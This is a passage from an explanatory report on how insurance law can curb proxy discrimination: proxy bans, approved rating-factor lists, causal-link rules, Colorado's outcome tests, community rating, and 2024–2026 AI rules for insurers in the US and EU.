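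The formula may also do more than the law requires. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* notes that insurers may not legally have to correct for proxying unless a protected group is also at a systematic disadvantage. If proxying favours the group, as it did some customers in the earlier examples, an insurer could argue that no correction is required.

A deeper objection is that the formula takes as given which data are permitted and which are banned. In their study of ethnicity, for example, Lindholm and colleagues treated sex as an ordinary rating factor, which a European insurer could not do. Credit scores raise the same problem. In the Federal Trade Commission's study, most of their effect on Black customers' predicted risk did not come from the scores standing in for race. A price that averaged out race would keep that part of the effect, so the formula offers little to someone who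 thinks insurers should not use credit scores at all.

The formula's effect also depends on which data the insurer chooses to use. In the earlier telematics example, the formula averages out the whole £200 difference between men and women before the insurer installs the devices, but only £50 of it afterwards, because braking is then a permitted factor with its own effect on claims.

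## Approved inputs, outcome tests and uniform premiums as legal rules

Lawmakers who want to do more than ban one input have usually restricted the other data insurers may use, required insurers to give reasons for using it, or checked how different groups fare. Some have abolished most price differences. They have rarely required insurers to average out a banned attribute.

### Banning obvious proxies as well

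A ban can name an attribute's best-known proxies as well as the attribute itself. GINA, the US genetic discrimination law, covers family history, participation in genetic research and visits to a genetic counsellor. Some states forbid insurers to use credit scores or ZIP codes. Outside insurance, New York and California have widened their legal definitions of race to include hairstyles such as braids and locks.

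Prince and Schwarcz expect such bans to stop a person from deliberately choosing a proxy, but not to stop a model from using less obvious data in its place. An examiner reading a list of inputs may not recognize that several of them together act as a proxy.

They accept that replacements may be slightly less accurate. The size of the loss depends on how many other inputs carry the same information. In the earlier example with five equally good clues to a driver's sex, a law would have to ban four of them to leave less than half of the price gap. For Huntington's disease, family history carries most of what an insurer could learn without a test. A ban on both test results and family history would cut the proxied share from about half to almost nothing, unless the insurer could identify affected parents from other records. Proxy bans therefore work much better for rare inherited conditions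 than for sex or race.

When a rule bans a proxy, insurers also lose whatever else the proxy measures. Credit scores predict claims within each racial group, so banning them also removes information about risk that race doesn't explain.

There is little evidence that these bans work. Prince and Schwarcz cite a review of GINA's first ten years in court, which found no claims that an employer had acted against someone because of a genetic test result. Most cases concerned family history or breaches of privacy. Employers may have obeyed the ban on using test results, had little interest in them, or used them without workers being able to tell.

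### Lists of approved factors

With a list of approved factors, insurers may use only what the law or a regulator has allowed, rather than anything that isn't banned. Lawmakers and regulators therefore don't have to predict which proxies a model might use.

US individual health insurance follows this approach and allows only a few factors. Prince and Schwarcz argue that two of them, location and the number of people insured, predict costs for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. Age and smoking do reflect health, but Congress chose to allow them.

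California has a longer list of approved inputs for motor insurance. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to base prices on three factors in decreasing order of importance: driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner may add others that have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss", and has added type of vehicle, driver training and marital status. The ranking stops insurers from giving a customer's address more weight than their driving record.

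California's longer list of approved factors still lets insurers use proxies for sex. Vehicle type is an approved factor, and in Demirci's study, the extra risk that insurers assigned to cars favoured by young men roughly doubled after the state removed sex in 2019. A factor meets the statutory standard if it predicts losses, as a good proxy does. Prince and Schwarcz note that the commissioner can also require insurers to show that a new factor predicts risk for reasons unrelated to race or income. But insurers can get more information from a factor already on the list by dividing it more finely. "Type of vehicle" could mean five classes or several thousand models, and the models reveal far more about who drives them.

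In September 2026, California Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed removing marital status from the list of approved inputs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Demirci found no sign that insurers had used marital status as a substitute for sex, so removing it would probably do little to reduce that kind of proxying.

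Prince and Schwarcz call approved lists one of the most effective remedies, but perhaps the least likely to work because the change is so radical. Both American examples come from lines of insurance that the law requires people to buy, or once did. Where insurance is voluntary, a short list would prevent insurers from responding to risks that customers know about. Britain applied the idea more narrowly, to genetic tests. An advisory committee reviewed which tests insurers could take into account, and insurers could still use ordinary medical information.

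### Requiring a plausible causal link

A regulator can also make insurers explain why a factor predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz illustrate this with a life insurer that analyses applicants' photographs. Stained teeth suggest smoking and baggy eyes suggest poor sleep, so both have a plausible link to early death, while skin colour and hairstyle do not. Prince and Schwarcz would accept a plausible explanation without proof. They would ask only about the variables that matter most, because some models use 70,000 or more.

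In *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. Insurance Commissioner* (1984), a Pennsylvania court upheld a finding that charging men more for motor insurance was unfair discrimination, partly because being male does not itself cause accidents. In 2019, New York's regulator warned life insurers that using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality could break the law.

Insurers dislike the requirement that factors be causal. Neil Sprackling, who ran the American life and health business of the reinsurer Swiss Re, said in The Actuary's *Big Data, Big Discussions* (2022) that many established underwriting factors are not. The industry had lobbied against a provision in Colorado's bill that would have banned factors that merely correlate with risk. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) prefers asking insurers for a "rational explanation". It objected to Colorado's phrase "direct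 relationship" to mortality because the phrase might imply a cause of death.

Insurers can easily supply a rational explanation for using a factor. They can say that builders drive further, or that people who pay bills late are careless drivers, and a regulator without data on mileage or care cannot tell whether either explanation is true. A stricter standard would exclude factors whose link to claims is real but unexplained, which could include credit scores.

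An insurer can overcharge for a factor even when that factor is proven to cause claims. Prince and Schwarcz write that a factor with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy, but in an earlier example a large engine raised claims by £200 and the price by £440. A rule requiring a causal link would let the insurer keep using engine size without limiting how much it charges for it.

### Testing outcomes

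A regulator can check which groups insurers refuse or charge more, instead of examining inputs. Disparate-impact law already uses this kind of test in housing, but Prince and Schwarcz doubt that it can stop models from using proxies. A model that predicts insurance claims serves a legitimate purpose by design, and they see no obvious alternative for a plaintiff to propose.

But a claimant could propose the averaging formula, which they also recommend. A court would have to decide how much accuracy an insurer must give up, and the claimant would need data that insurers rarely release.

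#### Colorado's 2021 law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other traits. The data include credit scores, shopping habits, locations, education and occupation. The state can enforce the ban without waiting for a customer to sue.

Discrimination is unfair under the act if three things are true:

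- the data correlate with a protected trait;
- their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait;
- the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses.

Under the third condition, higher premiums for a group are lawful if the group's losses justify them, so the act does not require equal outcomes. The act also excludes many traditional underwriting factors, unless an insurer tests them as part of a model that also uses outside data. Insurers do not have to ask customers about their race.

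The act left the details to the state's Division of Insurance. Regulation 10-1-1 first applied to life insurers, and the Division extended it to motor and health insurers on 15 October 2025 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). All three types of insurer must have procedures to find out whether outside data and models lead to unfair discrimination by race, and must correct any that tests reveal. Motor and health insurers had to send a progress report by December 2025 and their first annual compliance report by July 2026.

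But the Division has never adopted the tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* first excused life insurers from describing any testing in their December 2024 reports. A version reissued on 10 June 2026 also excuses motor and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for each line, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the act passed, insurers must have a system for detecting discrimination, but no rule defines how much discrimination is too much.

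#### The draft test, step by step

The fullest proposal is a September 2023 draft for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It would work as follows:

1. A life insurer that uses outside data in underwriting estimates the race of everyone who has applied since it began doing so. It uses BIFSG, the method based on names and addresses, and sorts people into Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white groups.
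2. It compares each minority group's approval rate with that of white applicants. It may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05, and is at least five percentage points, the insurer must investigate further.
4. It makes a similar comparison of premiums per $1,000 of cover. Here the trigger is a statistically significant difference and a rate at least 5% above the average for all policies. If the average is $2.00, the trigger is $2.10, or an extra $50 a year on a $500,000 policy.
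5. To investigate, the insurer fits two regression models of its approvals or premiums, one without race and one with it. If the coefficient on any item of outside data differs between them, the draft treats that item as unfairly discriminatory.
6. The insurer takes reasonable steps to correct the problem, and reports its results to the Division every year.

The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that a small insurer may have too few applicants for a statistically significant result. For example, if an insurer approves 90% of its 2,000 white applicants but has only 100 Black applicants, the approval rates would have to differ by nearly 8 points to be significant. With a very large sample, almost any difference is significant, but the five-point threshold screens out the trivial ones.

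Errors in estimating race can also hide a disparity. If two groups are equal in size and the labels are right for 80% of each, a true difference of 8 points will be measured as 4.8, which is below the threshold. The actuaries add that using different census data, or a different way of assigning people to groups based on probabilities, can change the result.

They also asked why the draft did not let insurers adjust for health history, an ordinary reason to refuse life cover. Without that adjustment, the first comparison is likely to raise false alarms. The later regressions include medical factors, which partly addresses the objection.

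The final comparison is more deeply flawed because, as the actuaries observed, adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. Almost every model could therefore fail a rule that treats any change as discrimination. The comparison can also miss proxying completely, because it models the insurer's decisions rather than its claims.

The earlier insurer charges £560 for a large engine and £440 for a small one, purely because of who drives them. A regression of those prices on engine size gives a coefficient of £120. Adding sex doesn't change it, since a man and a woman with the same engine pay the same. The insurer therefore passes, although the entire £120 is a charge for the driver's probable sex. If the regression used claims instead of prices, adding sex would reduce the coefficient from £120 to zero. The Federal Trade Commission avoided this mistake in its study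 of credit scores by modelling claims. Modelling claims is harder in life insurance, where most deaths come many years after the sale.

The ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, proposed its own version in 2024, with a choice of methods for estimating race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility but questioned whether Colorado has enough life insurance applications for the tests to work. It also asked what correcting a model would involve besides removing variables. In a later letter, the Academy (2024) agreed with critics that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because much of a life premium is set outside the model.

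#### What insurers could avoid, and what customers could see

An insurer could avoid these tests by not using outside data, even if its traditional factors produced a large racial gap. It could also pass by keeping a disparity just under the threshold. The act covers marketing, but the draft's tests cover only underwriting, so an insurer that never advertised in a minority district would pass.

In a letter to the governor, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Support for SB21-169, Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination Practices in Insurance* (2021), consumer groups backed the law and warned that insurers' algorithms might inadvertently perpetuate systemic racism. Customers will see little of the evidence because the documents that insurers file under the act are confidential. Nobody may use them in a private lawsuit, though the commissioner may publish aggregated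 figures.

By contrast, federal law makes most US mortgage lenders publish data on applicants' race, sex and income, which researchers have used to find redlining. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that outsiders could use similar data to check whether a model is using other information as a proxy for a protected trait. They imagine two employers with similar hiring software, only one of which pays for its workers' health insurance. If that employer hired far fewer people who had taken genetic tests than the other did, its software would probably be inferring genetic risk, because only that employer gains from avoiding workers with a high risk.

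### Community rating and what sustains it

Pure community rating charges everyone the same premium, so inferring a person's sex, race or genetics has no effect on what they pay. US health insurance comes fairly close to this because its list of approved rating factors is short. Community rating also encourages adverse selection, so governments usually support it with other measures.

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 200 of them high-risk, the single price settled at £200 with mild selection and no support, and insurance covered 56% of expected losses. If a **mandate** makes everyone buy, the price falls to £160 and insurance covers all losses. The 800 low-risk people each pay £60 more than their expected losses, which funds a £240 discount for each high-risk person.

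A **subsidy** leaves people free to choose whether to buy insurance. Suppose the government pays whatever part of the premium exceeds £100. Then 400 low-risk and 175 high-risk people buy, the premium is about £191, and insurance covers 69% of losses. The government pays £52,500. Prices cannot spiral, because the government, not the buyers, pays for any increase in the premium. US health subsidies similarly limit what eligible households pay for a standard plan to a share of their income. This helps explain why the market continued after Congress cut the federal penalty for being uninsured to zero from 2019.

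Neither measure stops insurers from competing for healthy customers. Suppose everyone must buy at £160, and one insurer attracts 500 low-risk and 50 high-risk people, while its rival gets 300 low-risk and 150 high-risk people. The first makes £18,000 and the second loses £18,000. Under **risk adjustment**, the first insurer pays the second £18,000, so neither gains from avoiding sick people. The scheme needs a model that predicts each customer's costs, which is the same kind of inference used for a different purpose. Insurers can still profit by attracting customers whose costs the model overestimates or by recording more diagnoses.

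Public **reinsurance** lowers everyone's premium by paying part of the bills of a few extremely expensive patients. Prince and Schwarcz cite a report about an Iowa teenager whose treatment cost $1 million a month. Colorado has federal approval to run a reinsurance scheme from 2023 to 2027, according to a letter from CMS, the federal health insurance agency (2026).

Insurers evade community rating mainly by trying to attract healthier customers. Prince and Schwarcz describe an insurer that used a square-dancing event to recruit healthy older people. An insurer can also leave out benefits that sick people need. US law forbids marketing and benefits that discourage people with serious health needs from joining, but it is hard to prove that an event like the dance was meant to discourage them. Healthy customers can also leave the pool. In 2018 the Trump administration let insurers sell short-term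 plans that lasted up to 364 days and could be renewed for up to 36 months. Insurers could price these plans by medical history, which made them cheap for healthy people and raised costs for people who stayed in the pool.

### Rules for insurers' AI in late 2026

Most new rules for insurers' AI require tests, records and oversight, and leave the choice of rating factors alone.

New York's regulator issued Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. According to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*, the letter covers pricing and underwriting by every insurer authorised in the state and does not follow the commissioners' national model. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) explains that insurers must show that outside data and AI systems are actuarially valid and must analyse them for unlawful discrimination.

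The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes that analysis as a mandatory three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether similar customers in a protected group fare disproportionately badly. If they do, it must find a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it has one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its business needs. These steps resemble a disparate-impact case, except that the insurer has to look for the alternative itself. Unlike Colorado, New York sets no numerical threshold. The letter is guidance, not a statute, though Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024) treats it as a sign of what the regulator will enforce.

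Elsewhere in the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023. The bulletin takes effect only where a state issues it. It states that existing discrimination law applies to AI and that insurers should have a written programme for managing the risks, but it adds no bans on using particular attributes. Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* reports that the NAIC sought views in 2025 on a possible model law.

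The NAIC has also written a set of questions for regulators to put to insurers, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026 (Monitaur, *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*, 2026), and the NAIC aims to adopt a final version at its autumn national meeting (NAIC minutes, 2026). Regulators do not have to use it (Hilton, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025), but industry trade groups have criticised it heavily (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

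Two other states are still deciding what to do. Connecticut has proposed continuing tests of AI in underwriting and claims. Its proposal would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). California is asking insurers how they use and oversee AI and wants answers by 30 December. It will hold a public workshop on 15 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

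The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI used for motor or home insurance. Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias, which would make it easier to test for proxying.

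The act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

*The Use of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2020), from the European consumer group BEUC, called for independent public monitoring of proxy discrimination, a ban on unfair rating criteria, and premiums based only on information directly relevant to the customer's risk or cost. Under the AI Act, developers of insurance systems assess their own compliance before they put a system on the market. Sprackling, speaking for insurers, also wanted regulators to look beyond outcomes, because biased input data will produce biased results.

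### Which rule suits which purpose

If a ban is meant to share risk, community rating does this best, because low-risk customers pay part of other people's costs whatever the insurer knows. A list of approved inputs also shares risk, and the shorter the list, the more risk is shared. Colorado's outcome test does much less, because the act allows differences that losses explain, which are the ones risk sharing is supposed to remove.

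People who are afraid of genetic tests need to know in advance what information an insurer can use against them. They can find out from a list of approved inputs, because insurers can't use anything else to set prices. A proxy ban can also help if it names the activities that people might avoid, as GINA does with genetic counselling and taking part in research. Colorado's regulation doesn't help them because it tests only for race.

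Outcome tests suit the aim of countering past discrimination better than any other aim, because they show how whole groups fare. New York's search for alternatives could narrow a gap between groups even where an insurer has a good explanation for it. But neither state's rules require insurers to ignore a group's losses where past mistreatment has raised them. To require that, a legislature would have to exclude the factors that reflect the disadvantage, such as credit scores, or adopt community rating.

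To prevent stereotyping, a law should connect the price to what a person does. Proposition 103 ranks driving record and mileage first, and a causal rule favours measured behaviour over group membership. Outcome tests compare averages, so they would not reveal that an insurer had charged a careful young man for other men's accidents. Community rating would stop the insurer from charging him more than other people, but he would still pay as much as a reckless driver.

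Considering privacy changes how these rules compare. Approved lists and community rating give insurers less reason to collect data, while a causal rule may encourage them to monitor driving or health more closely. An outcome test for race requires an insurer to estimate every applicant's race, including that of applicants who don't want it estimated.
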